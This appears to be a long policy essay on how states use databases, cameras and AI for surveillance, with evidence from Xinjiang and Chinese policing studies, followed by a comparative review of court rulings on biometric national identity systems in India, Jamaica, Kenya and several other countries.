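Chinese officials recorded details as small as a person's exact height and the colour of their car, and linked them to the person's national identity number. Authorities in Xinjiang also collected DNA samples, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65, and police databases can link these to the same number.

Much of the other information came from machines. Cameras, some with face recognition, supplied pictures, and "wifi sniffers" picked up the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers. The platform also drew on information from parcel deliveries, petrol stations, electricity use, and the entry systems of housing estates and schools.

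| Data | What officials treated as suspicious |
|---|---|
| Phone registration | Using a phone registered to somebody else, or having a relative with a new number |
| Phone contents | Any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp and many VPNs |
| Location of phone, identity card or car | Leaving one's registered area without police permission, or going "off-grid" |
| Electricity use | Using more than "normal" |
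| Vehicle records | Driving a car registered to somebody else |
| Habits at home | Avoiding the front door, or not socialising with neighbours |

Checkpoints supplied data to the platform, and officers there acted on its results. Some checkpoints received its warnings in real time, so officers could stop people as they arrived. The authorities described the checkpoints as "filters" or "sieves". Depending on the threat they thought someone posed, they might forbid that person to leave China, leave their home district or enter public places. They put others under house arrest or in a camp.

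This let the state restrict some people tightly while most workers kept moving, which the economy needed. Under Mao Zedong, the state had tied nearly everyone to the place where they were registered.

### From a flag to a camp

A flag did not send anyone to a camp by itself. The usual sequence had four steps:

1. The platform found an irregularity and sent a task to a local official's phone.
2. The official questioned the person, often at home, and filled in a form in the app.
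3. Officials considered the result alongside other information about the person's "general performance".
4. Police took some of these people to camps. Neither prosecutors nor courts appear to have been involved.

The platform flagged one woman, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, for "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and her sister answered when researchers called that number. Ms. T's entry recorded the length of the four calls to the second.

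Ms. T's entry comes from a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 people detained in part of Aksu prefecture between mid-2016 and late 2018. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses the file, which gives a reason for each detention, usually in a sentence or two. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on the list, and two experts on Xinjiang judged it authentic.

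The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about 10% of the detentions, and did not accuse even these people of committing or plotting violence. About four in five of these people were listed because of a relative. Elsewhere in the spreadsheet, one person's offence was losing an identity card that somebody else then used.

Another man had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s. No camera or phone could have recorded that, so the information must have come from an old file or someone's memory. The platform made such information easier to combine with newer data, but it still depended on older ways of informing on people.

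### Simple rules and many officials

Much of the platform seems to have run on if-then rules, such as "if the driver of a car is not its registered owner, investigate the driver". A programmer could have written that rule decades ago. Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system also used more advanced analysis.

Sania and colleagues go further and say that simple rules, rather than machine-learning predictions, determined detentions. They cite a local government report that Human Rights Watch had also used, so this is not independent confirmation. The evidence supports the slightly weaker conclusion that simple rules were enough to bring many people to officials' attention.

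AI did help supply the platform with observations. The app used software from the Chinese company Face++ to check whether a person's face matched the photograph on their identity card. Sania and colleagues report that some cameras feeding the platform had algorithms meant to pick out Uyghur faces. Chinese officials described the whole system as "sophisticated" and able to target criminals "with precision", but the Aksu list contradicts this.

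The authorities may have cared more about meeting arrest quotas than about precision. An official who had helped run the system told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that every area had a quota. Officials began by detaining people accused of spreading terrorist videos or joining riots. To fill the quotas, they then detained people who argued with neighbours, drank or were lazy, and accused them of extremism. Because the quotas set how many people were detained, a better model would have made little difference to that number.

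The platform also needed many workers. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit and watch residents, and some had to stay regularly in Muslim families' homes. That is about one official for every 65 Turkic Muslims, close to the Stasi's ratio. The comparison is rough because these officials had other duties, the figure may be a total for several years, and it excludes the police. Still, it gives no evidence that automation had replaced human surveillance.

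The work exhausted officials. One described colleagues whose eyes were red with tiredness from keeping up with the platform's demands. The official interviewed in 2019 said that nobody could finish all the checks if they took them seriously, so staff began asking leading questions. When the system lost track of a villager, they would ask whether he had been working in his fields. If he said yes, they recorded that all was well. Later, they rarely marked anyone as suspicious.

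Meanwhile, other parts of the government used the platform's data to screen applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and to select workers for a programme that sent Uyghurs to factories in other parts of China, often under coercion. CETC also built a system of the same name in Yinchuan, capital of the Ningxia region, where many Hui Muslims live. It cost nearly $43 million, according to a procurement document from January 2020. It is unclear how the police use it.

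Xinjiang therefore only partly supports the labour argument. The state gained a great deal of control by linking identity data to phones, cars and checkpoints, but it needed a very large number of officials to do so. The detailed evidence ends around 2020, before language models could read case notes or query a database, so it can't show how many of those officials the state would need now.

### What databases did before modern AI

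China had been linking identity records for policing long before the Xinjiang platform. The Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield Project in 1998 and had completed the first phase by 2005. Each local system held residents' photographs, identity numbers, addresses and household members, and a separate list of people the police considered a threat to stability. Terminals in hotels, internet cafés and stations scanned identity cards. If a petitioner on the list booked a ticket to Beijing to complain about local officials, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the trip.

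In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) estimated the project's effects from its uneven rollout. In Xu's theory, a dictator can't tell determined opponents from those who are merely unhappy, because people hide their opposition to the government. The dictator can spend money on welfare and public services for everybody, which keeps the unhappy majority from joining a protest. But if surveillance reveals who the determined opponents are, arresting them becomes cheaper than keeping everyone content. The theory therefore predicts that better surveillance brings more targeted arrests and less generous public spending.

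About 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, had finished the first phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how police spending changed in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the new systems, spending in both groups would have followed the same trend. After 2005, counties in the early prefectures spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts than expected from that trend. A second method, which adjusts for each county's spending in the previous year, gave an increase of 3.6%. Xu treats the two results as upper and lower bounds.

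To study arrests, Xu looked at a later phase that installed street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in three waves completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Xu took 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017 from a US congressional commission's database. The cameras were associated with about 0.1 extra political prisoners per county each year, which is a large rise compared with the average of 0.13 but only about 63 people a year across all the pilot counties. The result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where repression is heaviest.

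Spending on welfare and farming grew more slowly in the counties that completed the first phase early, as the theory predicts. The camera counties also had about 2.4% fewer hospital beds than expected, though the numbers of welfare centres and schoolchildren did not change measurably.

This is good evidence that linked databases and cameras made targeted repression easier. It is weaker evidence about the number of people affected, since the database can include only detentions that somebody outside the government heard about. Police budgets also pay for fighting ordinary crime. By 2017, the pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than the others. This may be because the police had already arrested most local activists or because activists had learned to avoid the cameras, but Xu could not establish which.

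The study provides little evidence about AI in particular, because the first phase was mostly databases and card scanners. Police added face recognition to the cameras only later.

### Did face recognition reduce unrest?

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested the effect of AI more directly. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. The reports came from a database that software compiles from news articles. They then searched almost 3 million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and security agencies bought from companies that make face recognition. One contract, in Heilongjiang province, was for a system to cover at least 30 million people.

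When reported unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, which suggests that the police were mostly reacting to it.

It is harder to show that the purchases worked. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make face recognition look as if it caused protests. The economists got around this by using the weather. Officials can't choose the weather, but it affects whether people come out to protest, especially on days when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. If the technology suppresses protest, then weather that favours protest should lead to less unrest in places where the police already have more of it. In simplified form, they estimated

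unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (weather × AI).

Here "AI" is the stock of contracts the police had built up by the previous quarter, and "weather" measures how favourable conditions were for unrest. The estimates were 0.92 for *b* and −0.23 for *c*. In a place with an average stock, a given improvement in the weather raised unrest by 0.92 units. With a stock one standard deviation higher, it raised unrest by 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69 units, about a quarter less. Where police had also bought many cameras, the effect of the weather fell by more than half. Cameras without the software made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies.

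Police departments that bought the technology also hired fewer officers a year later, and more of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is the most direct evidence for the labour argument, that police forces with the technology need fewer new people to watch the streets.

The result has weak points. Officials controlled how much AI they bought, though not the weather, so places that bought a lot may have differed in other ways. Beraja and colleagues checked several possibilities, including past unrest and local leaders' hopes of promotion, and none explained the pattern. In the version without extra population controls, *c* is significant only at the 10% level. The researchers also identified AI contracts by supplier, so some may have been for fairly ordinary equipment. The unrest figures come from news reports in a country that censors its press, although the pattern was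 similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are.

Even if the estimate is right, it covers only local unrest over a few years. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China's political stability is mainly due to AI. They also did not measure how the police used the software, so the study can't show how many protests stopped because officers identified someone and how many because people stayed home because they feared the cameras.

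Police demand also helped the industry. Companies that won a police contract after unrest were producing about 49% more software products two years later, including products for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting.

### The same features in six countries

China's experience may not carry over to other countries, because its police answer to no independent court or free press. But Sania and colleagues found similar features in six systems across democracies and autocracies, including the Xinjiang platform. They followed each system through ten stages, from the first idea to its current state. The features that helped authoritarian practices included exemptions for security agencies and vague definitions of a suspect.

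Human review was weak in several of the systems. Lavender, an Israeli military system, recommended people in Gaza as targets. The Israeli military said that analysts checked whether each target met the legal criteria, but investigative reporters found that the analysts sometimes spent 20 seconds confirming that the target was male. American police officers must record a reason for each search of number-plate reader data, but many gave reasons too vague to audit.

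Sania and colleagues also found a danger in systems that nobody runs centrally. When police, shops, residents' associations and a private supplier share a network of cameras, no single body is clearly responsible for misuse. A network with thousands of owners is also harder to shut down than a central database, which a government can close by order.

The comparison shows that these features can occur in democracies, but not how common they are. The researchers chose systems that fitted existing categories of AI-enabled authoritarianism and had enough public documentation in English. These criteria tend to favour systems that had already caused a scandal. The researchers left the features that restrain abuse for later work. A study of dangers alone will make a democracy and a dictatorship seem more alike than they are, because courts, newspapers and elections appear in the comparison only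 when they fail.

### Reasons to doubt the labour argument

Sceptics can accept nearly all of this evidence and still doubt that AI adds much control. The Golden Shield Project stopped petitioners by matching identity cards against a list, and Xinjiang's rules needed little more than such matching. Once a state has a number for each person and checkpoints that read it, ordinary software may provide most of the control.

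Data quality is another problem. A model trained on Xinjiang's records would learn from detentions that officials made to fill quotas, and from forms on which tired staff had written that a villager was in his fields. It would reproduce those choices and make them look scientific. Even an accurate model produces mostly false alerts when few people in a population are dangerous, as the previous section showed.

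People who know that the state is watching hide what they think, so the opinions the software collects become less honest as surveillance increases. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in Foreign Affairs in 2022 that this could trap autocrats in a spiral in which AI confirms what they already believe because nobody dares to give it contrary evidence. Xu also accepts that repression can make people hide their opinions more, but expects governments to limit the problem by concealing most of the repression.

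People may also get used to being watched. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules because they watch themselves and each other. They argue that this effect weakens as people get used to the surveillance and reconsider the risk of disobeying.

These objections are stronger against the idea that AI lets a state know what its people think than against the idea that it lets a state control them. Detaining the wrong people still frightens the rest, and Xinjiang's authorities did not need to know accurately what anyone believed to keep a whole population indoors or at work. False alerts hardly limit a police force that can detain people until they prove their loyalty, though they do limit one that must justify its arrests to a judge.

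### Removing the officials who might refuse

Besides any gain in accuracy, cheaper analysis could give a state more control by replacing officials who might refuse, warn a friend or do the job badly. The Xinjiang officials who asked leading questions protected some villagers, whether out of conscience or exhaustion. They could do this only because the platform needed a person to visit the house and fill in the form. If software had checked the villagers' phone locations and written the reports, the officials would not have had that chance.

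A large secret police force is expensive and can turn against the ruler, as Xu points out, whereas digital surveillance needs fewer people and is easier to hide. In Xinjiang, the app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and during the campaign the authorities detained officials they considered disloyal.

Police still have to make arrests in person, so AI can't replace everyone who might refuse an order. But a state can restrict people's travel or phone service through a register, as Russia and Mexico do, without sending anyone to their homes. A ruler could then control many people with the help of a few programmers and administrators.

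So far this is mostly a forecast. The fall in police hiring in China is some evidence for it, but those departments may have saved on patrols without making their remaining officers any more obedient. No study has yet compared how often officials refuse orders with and without AI.

### Can the companies refuse instead?

If software takes over officials' work, the company that supplies it gains some of the officials' power to refuse. Several AI developers have written rules that use this power. Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to track people's locations or communications without their consent, and bans face recognition and predictive policing. OpenAI bars its customers from building face recognition databases without consent and from scoring people on their social behaviour.

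The rules have exceptions. In 2024 Anthropic said it would let selected government agencies use its models to analyse foreign intelligence, so its ban protects people outside the United States less than it protects Americans.

In early 2026 the US Defense Department challenged the ban by seeking to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a version of the labour argument. He wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and contacts without a warrant, and that AI can now assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

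Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. The department argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a government but not a company's management.

The two sides were partly talking about different things. Parnell ruled out illegal surveillance, but Amodei was worried about surveillance that the law still allows, such as analysing data bought from brokers, and a promise to obey the law doesn't protect against that.

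On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

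A company's refusal matters less if the government can go to a competitor. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. After criticism, OpenAI said it had added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. States can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer of such a model can't see how a police force uses it or switch it off.

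## What have courts allowed and forbidden?

A government can look for another supplier if one refuses to help, but if a court rules against its scheme, it has to change the scheme, appeal or ask parliament for a new law. Judges in at least seven countries, and at the European Union's highest court, have decided whether a state may demand biometrics or a national number from its residents. Many asked similar questions, but they struck down some schemes, narrowed others and approved a few.

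### The proportionality test

Privacy is not an absolute right, so judges need a way to decide when a government may limit it. Many use the proportionality test, which German courts developed and others have adapted. A law must first authorise the measure, which then has to pass four stages. This version comes from the Supreme Court of India's *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018), the main ruling on Aadhaar:

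1. Legitimate goal: the measure must have a proper aim, such as stopping the theft of subsidised grain.
2. Suitability: it must help to achieve that aim. Fingerprint checks that don't reduce theft would fail here.
3. Necessity: there must be no less restrictive measure that works equally well. A judge might ask whether a smartcard would do.
4. Balancing: the measure must not have a disproportionate impact on the people whose rights it limits.

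Canada's version, the Oakes test, is named after a 1986 case. Its first stage is stricter, since the aim must be important enough to justify overriding a right. The person complaining must show that the measure affects a right, and the government must then justify the measure. This burden of proof can decide a case when nobody has good evidence, for instance about how much fraud an identity system would prevent.

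### India upheld Aadhaar but cut parts of it

K.S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged Aadhaar in 2012. In 2017 his case led nine Supreme Court judges to confirm that India's constitution protects privacy. On 26 September 2018 a five-judge bench upheld the Aadhaar Act four to one. Justice A.K. Sikri wrote for three of the majority and Justice Ashok Bhushan wrote a separate concurring opinion, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of Aadhaar Act*.

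The majority accepted that enrolment is practically compulsory for anyone who needs state benefits. But they weighed that person's right to privacy against the same person's right to food, shelter and work. They thought Aadhaar intruded little on privacy, because it collected few details, and did a lot to secure the other right. On necessity, they wrote that even the petitioners had been unable to suggest a less intrusive method that would work.

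India's Supreme Court decided that Aadhaar was suitable for stopping the theft of benefits. Muralidharan and his colleagues published the Jharkhand experiment two years later, so the judges did not have its finding that fingerprint checks alone had not significantly reduced leakage. They had to rely largely on the government's account of what the system achieved.

They also relied on UIDAI's claim that its biometrics were 99.76% accurate. They reasoned that scrapping Aadhaar would hurt the 99.76% for the sake of an "unproven plea of exclusion of some". Even if the figure is right, 0.24% of 1.2 billion people is about 2.9 million. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the 12% failure rate that UIDAI gave for government services in 2018, though some of those people would have passed on another try. Bhushan answered that nothing in the Act lets officials refuse a benefit merely because a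 check fails. But in Jharkhand the dealers had no effective way to serve a family without a linked number.

### Why the majority saw no surveillance state

The petitioners argued that Aadhaar would let the state track people through their daily lives. The majority disagreed because UIDAI learns little from each check. UIDAI can tell which device sent the request, but not where the device is, and the Act forbids it to collect the purpose of the check. The majority added that the information stays in separate "silos", which nobody may merge.

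This is a fair description of UIDAI's own records, but it leaves out the other agencies' databases, which seeding has made easy to join.

The majority did cut or reinterpret several rules.

| Subject | Decision |
|---|---|
| Private companies (section 57) | They may not authenticate people on the basis of a contract. Any other use needs a law behind it |
| National security (section 33(2)) | Disclosure is allowed, but a joint secretary is too junior to order it |
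| Authentication records | UIDAI may keep them for six months, not archive them for five more years |
| Mobile phones | The order to link every number to Aadhaar is void, because no law backed it |
| Bank accounts | Compulsory linking is disproportionate |
| School admission | Schools may not require Aadhaar |
| Tax numbers | Compulsory linking is allowed |

In the security ruling, the judges accepted the disclosure of people's information without a court order in the interest of national security, but they wanted a more senior official to make the decision, preferably together with a judicial officer.

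The ruling on records also covered only UIDAI's copy. The agencies that request the checks keep their own logs for much longer, and they know which service the person wanted.

### Chandrachud's dissent

Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, dissenting, would have struck down the whole Aadhaar programme. He agreed that getting benefits to the right people was a legitimate aim, and he used essentially the same test as the majority, but he thought the government had failed to prove that less intrusive methods would not work. The majority, by contrast, had counted the lack of an alternative against the petitioners.

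He also wrote that a number seeded into every database, not just UIDAI's, links them, so anyone with access can build a profile of a person's life. He thought that officials could use the logs and the internet addresses of devices to trace where someone had used Aadhaar over the previous five years. UIDAI did not have the source code for its deduplication software, which belonged to a foreign company.

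Chandrachud also objected to the Act's safeguards. UIDAI ran the system, investigated complaints about it and decided whether anyone could be prosecuted for misusing it. On failed fingerprint checks, he wrote that "constitutional guarantees cannot be subject to the vicissitudes of technology". He would have frozen the data for a year and had it destroyed if Parliament did not pass a law that met his objections in that time.

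Chandrachud's other main ground for dissent was that the Aadhaar Act should not have passed as a money bill, because it covered much besides public spending, including criminal offences and private use. In 2019 another bench of the Supreme Court doubted the majority's reasoning on this point and referred the question to a larger bench. Shanta Sinha, a children's rights campaigner, and others asked the court to review its Aadhaar ruling, but it refused in January 2021, with Chandrachud again dissenting.

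### Jamaica struck down the whole Act

Seven months after the Indian ruling, three judges of the Supreme Court of Jamaica unanimously struck down the country's identity law in *Julian J Robinson v The Attorney General of Jamaica* (2019). The claimant, an opposition member of parliament, supported a national identity system in principle but objected to this one.

The 2017 Act required every citizen and resident to enrol and made it a crime to refuse without a reasonable excuse. Public bodies had to demand the new number or card before providing goods or services, and nobody could get a new passport without a number. The database had to include each person's photograph, fingerprints, eye colour and signature. It could also include iris scans, vein patterns, blood type and, if some of these were unavailable, footprints.

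The law was not yet in force, so the Attorney General argued that the case was premature and that regulations would add the missing safeguards. Justice David Batts replied that waiting for the regulations would abdicate the court's responsibility.

Batts applied the Oakes test and found no evidence that fraud was widespread enough to justify such measures, or that existing identity documents didn't work. He wrote that if the aim was to prevent corruption, the Act treated all Jamaicans as corrupt. He also called it discriminatory, because foreign visitors could use the same services without the card.

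The Act's stated aims included gathering statistics on people's "commercial, industrial, social, economic and general activities". Chief Justice Bryan Sykes pointed out that names and fingerprints reveal nothing about economic activity. The state could learn about it only by recording how people used their identity numbers, and the Act didn't forbid that. Sykes also found that the new authority could obtain a person's DNA profile to verify identity, but the rule requiring a court order to release identity information did not cover DNA.

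Batts reviewed both sides of the Indian case and adopted Chandrachud's dissenting view, including his argument that a person has many identities and the state must not reduce them to one number. Sykes drew on the same dissent to argue that the database needed an independent body to supervise it.

The dissent influenced the Jamaican judges but probably did not decide the outcome. Batts wrote, with good reason, that the Act would also fail under the Indian majority's approach. India had no criminal penalty for refusing to enrol, collected less data, and had shown that benefits were being stolen. Batts thought the Indian majority had accepted compulsion only because it was limited to welfare. This slightly understates what the majority allowed, since they also let the government require Aadhaar from taxpayers.

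Sykes may have been too generous to India in contrasting the two systems. He wrote that there was no evidence the Indian government had ever intended to use Aadhaar data for anything except identification. But UIDAI had already suggested using the Aadhaar number to view residents across schemes.

Courts usually remove the unlawful parts of an Act and leave the rest. Sykes found several sections unobjectionable, and Robinson's lawyer took no position on whether they should survive. The judges struck down the entire Act because the scheme depended on everyone joining, and they did not think the rest could work without the compulsory parts.

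### Kenya has repeatedly stopped and restarted

Kenya's High Court has never ruled out a national digital identity system. It has removed the most intrusive parts and told the government to prepare properly before starting, which the government has twice failed to do.

A 2018 Kenyan law created a central population register, which became known as Huduma Namba, or "service number". According to Melbourne Law School, the government meant it to be the "single source of truth" about people's identity. Three human rights bodies, including the Nubian Rights Forum, challenged it. The first major ruling was the High Court's *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others* (2020).

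Kenyan judges ruled that collecting DNA and GPS coordinates to identify people was intrusive and unnecessary, and that doing so without specific legal authority was unconstitutional (Kenya Law, 2021). They allowed the rest of the system to proceed once the government had put comprehensive rules in place, according to *R v Joe Mucheru and 2 others ex parte Katiba Institute*, a summary by the Nairobi research centre CIPIT.

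Parliament had meanwhile passed a Data Protection Act. The Act requires an impact assessment, a study of the risks to people and how to reduce them, before any data processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. The government began issuing Huduma cards without one. In October 2021 Justice Jairus Ngaah quashed the rollout and ordered an assessment, even though the government had collected most of the data before the Act existed. The Court of Appeal later refused to suspend his orders. It found that the government was already complying and had come to court too late, according to The Standard's *Court dismisses plea to roll out Huduma Namba over data safety*.

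A new government replaced Huduma Namba with Maisha Namba, meaning "life number". On 5 December 2023 Justice John Chigiti suspended the new scheme, also for lack of an impact assessment, according to Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*. He lifted the order the following February, according to Sakwa K (2024) in *High Court Lifts Suspension of Maisha Namba Rollout*. The Standard reported that he did so because a similar case was already before another division of the court. His decision therefore did not settle whether the scheme was lawful.

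That other case, brought by the legal aid group Haki na Sheria and the Katiba Institute, led to a second suspension on 25 July 2024. Justice Lawrence Mugambi reasoned that the damage would be difficult to undo if the scheme turned out to be unconstitutional, according to Biometric Update's *Kenyan high court pauses national digital ID for third time*. He lifted the order less than three weeks later, after the government told him that about 1.2 million people were waiting for identity cards and that some could lose jobs without them. Biometric Update's *Kenya's digital ID delivery back on* reported that he found a long halt would harm the public.

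Both of Mugambi's reasons were sensible, but they supported opposite decisions. Mass enrolment is hard to reverse, which favours an early halt. However, the government had made Maisha Namba the way to get an ordinary identity card, so halting it hurt people who did not object to the scheme.

The August order only ended the temporary halt and left the constitutional challenge pending, although Agathis describes it as effectively dismissing the constitutional claims. There has been no public sign of a final ruling since. *Kenya's Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards* (Diarra, 2026) reports that the rollout had reached 1.7 million cards by July 2026.

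### Fingerprints in the Philippines, Taiwan, Mauritius and Europe

One of the earliest rulings came from the Philippines. In 1996 President Fidel Ramos ordered a national computerised identity system without asking Congress. The Supreme Court struck the order down in *Ople v. Torres* in July 1998. The court held that a system people would need in order to deal with the government was a matter for Congress, and that the order put privacy at risk because it did not specify which biometrics officials would take or what they could do with them.

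In September 2005, Taiwan's Constitutional Court struck down a rule requiring everyone aged 14 or over to give fingerprints to get a new identity card. It had suspended the rule in June, weeks before it was due to take effect. The law did not state what the fingerprints were for. The government suggested several uses, such as preventing forgery and identifying bodies and lost people with dementia, but the judges thought these did not justify fingerprinting nearly the whole population. They said that any future fingerprint database would need a law that set out a compelling purpose and forbade other uses.

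The Supreme Court of Mauritius ruled in 2015 that the state could require people to give fingerprints for an identity card, but could not keep the prints in a central database under the safeguards that then existed. Maharajah Madhewoo, who had brought the case, lost an appeal to the Privy Council in London, the highest court for Mauritius. He then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the main treaty on civil and political rights but can't enforce its decisions. In 2021 the committee found that Mauritius had violated his privacy, because it had not given enough information about how it protected the fingerprints stored on the cards from copying or misuse.

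The European Union requires two fingerprints in the chip of national identity cards. After a German man refused to give his, the EU Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that the requirement was justified because fingerprints make cards harder to forge and help officials check a holder whose face has changed. The court gave weight to the prints staying on the card and to the rule that the issuing authority must delete its own copy of them within 90 days, unless another law lets it keep the copy.

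The judges nevertheless declared the EU regulation invalid because lawmakers had used the wrong procedure. The regulation should have had the unanimous support of the member states. The court let it stay in force until the end of 2026 at the latest, so that governments could keep issuing cards while replacing it.

### Mexico's courts disagree

In 2021, Mexico tried to build a register of mobile phone users that included their names and biometrics. The Supreme Court struck it down in April 2022, finding that it failed the necessity test because there were less intrusive ways to fight crimes such as extortion.

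The phone registry that Mexico began in January 2026 has a similar purpose to the 2021 scheme, but people can register with an ordinary official document. One of the bodies that challenged the 2021 scheme, the independent data protection institute INAI, can't challenge this one because Mexico abolished the institute in 2025.

Two appeal courts in Mexico City have since disagreed on whether a person may refuse to take part while their case is pending. Biometric Update reported that in March 2026 the 14th Collegiate Court revoked one phone user's exemption from the registry, partly because of the search for missing people. On 26 June the 20th Collegiate Court ruled on the biometric identity platform and reached the opposite conclusion about the public interest. It thought letting someone withhold their biometrics did little harm, because the authorities had other powers to identify people and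 investigate crimes.

*New Judicial Criteria on Mandatory Biometric Data Collection* (2026), by the Mexican law firm Basham, explains that the court that ruled in June also wanted strict scrutiny of any compulsory collection of biometrics. The court was particularly concerned about combining biometrics with records of people's habits and movements. It called a person's right to control such information "personal digital sovereignty".

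The two decisions do not directly contradict each other, since giving a phone company an identity document is less intrusive than giving the state an iris scan. Neither decision binds other courts or settles whether the underlying law is valid.

### Why similar tests gave different answers

The rulings differed partly because the schemes did. Jamaica threatened people with prosecution, and Kenya wanted DNA. Where the state kept the biometrics mattered too. Taiwan lost in court over its plan for a central store of fingerprints, while the EU, which kept them on cards, won. Mauritius lost its central store but kept the prints on the cards, and then failed to convince the UN committee that the cards were safe.

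The burden of proof explains some of the remaining differences between the rulings. Sikri and Chandrachud had the same scant evidence about alternatives to Aadhaar, but Sikri held the lack of evidence against the challengers and Chandrachud held it against the government. Batts also held it against the government, because the Oakes test requires the state to justify limiting a right. A Dutch court did much the same in the SyRI case, where the government had kept its risk model secret.

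Judges also had to consider the effects of striking a system down, so a government can improve its chances in court by enrolling people first. Jamaica's Act was not yet in force, and striking it down took nothing away from anyone. In India, more than a billion people already had numbers, and the majority of the judges refused to cancel even the enrolments made before there was any law, because of the "unnecessary burden" of doing them all again.

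Mass enrolment alone doesn't prevent a court from blocking a system, though. Kenya had already registered tens of millions of people when Justice Ngaah stopped Huduma Namba in 2021, but they still had their old identity cards. By 2024 new applicants could no longer get the old cards, and the court relented.

### What governments did next

| Ruling | Outcome | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 1998 | Struck down | Congress passed an identity law in 2018 |
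| Taiwan, 2005 | Fingerprint rule struck down | Cards issued without fingerprints |
| Mauritius, 2015 | Allowed with cuts | Fingerprints kept on the cards |
| India, 2018 | Allowed with cuts | New law in 2019, wider private use in 2025 |
| Jamaica, 2019 | Struck down | New Act in 2021 with voluntary enrolment |
| Kenya, 2020 | Allowed with cuts | New regulations, then cards |
| Kenya, 2021 | Delayed for procedure | Replaced by Maisha Namba |
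| Mexico, 2022 | Struck down | New phone registry in 2026 |
| EU, 2024 | Fingerprints upheld, procedure faulted | Same requirement adopted again in 2025 |

None of these rulings permanently ended a government's interest in identifying everyone, but several changed the system it built. Jamaica's second Act dropped both compulsory enrolment and the criminal penalty. Taiwan's government later planned a card with a chip, but suspended the project in January 2021 until there was a dedicated law for it. The EU case changed almost nothing for cardholders, who still have to give two fingerprints under the replacement regulation that member states approved in June 2025.

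India's Parliament amended the Aadhaar Act in 2019 and followed some of the court's instructions closely. It deleted section 57, let people who had enrolled as children cancel their numbers on turning 18, and allowed individuals to bring complaints about some offences. Only a secretary, the most senior rank in a ministry, may now order a disclosure for national security, but Parliament did not add the judicial officer the court had recommended.

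The same amendment brought back much of the private use that the court had stopped. It changed the banking and telecoms laws so that banks and phone companies could use Aadhaar to verify customers' identities with their consent. It also let the government approve other uses through rules. The first rules, made in 2020, covered purposes such as good governance and preventing waste in welfare.

On 31 January 2025 the government extended those rules to private companies. A company can now apply to use Aadhaar authentication for purposes that include innovation, the spread of knowledge and "ease of living". It sends its proposal to the relevant ministry, and UIDAI examines the application before the central government approves it.

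These rules at least formally address the court's objection that a private contract is not a law. They do less to address its other objection, that companies could exploit people's information commercially, because purposes like "ease of living" could cover almost any service. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, has argued that the rules revive what the court struck down.

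The strongest remaining protection is that companies must tell customers about other ways to prove their identity and may not refuse service to anyone who declines to use Aadhaar. This helps customers only if staff know the rule and follow it.

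## Which legal limits have held?

A legal limit on an identity system counts as tested only if someone with power tried to cross it, such as a detective with a magistrate's order or a ministry with a new decree. It held if the attempt failed. India's rule that companies may not turn away customers who decline to use Aadhaar, for example, will be tested only when a company tries to ignore it.

In this section, a legal limit has "held" if no successful breach of it is publicly known. Some admired safeguards have never faced an attempt to get round them. Others may look stronger than they are, because an agency that gets round a limit in secret leaves no evidence for outsiders to find.

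### The Goa fingerprints

In January 2013 someone raped a seven-year-old girl in a school washroom in Goa. The Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), India's federal detective agency, had fingerprints from the scene but no suspect. According to *Unique Identification Disaster* (Patil and Desai, 2014), the CBI first asked UIDAI for all its data on residents of the state, then for data on three particular people. When UIDAI refused, the CBI sent it the fingerprints on a disc and asked it to search its database for a match.

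UIDAI told the CBI that searching its database would violate people's privacy, and that it didn't have the technology to do it. A magistrate had sided with the CBI, and in February 2014 the Bombay High Court ordered experts to find out what the database could do. UIDAI appealed to the Supreme Court, warning of a flood of similar demands and saying the system was "for civilian use and for non-forensic purposes", according to Business Standard's *Aadhaar cannot be mandatory*.

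In *Unique Identification Authority of India v. Central Bureau of Investigation*, the Supreme Court of India suspended a High Court order on 24 March 2014 and barred UIDAI from transferring anyone's biometrics to another agency without that person's written consent.

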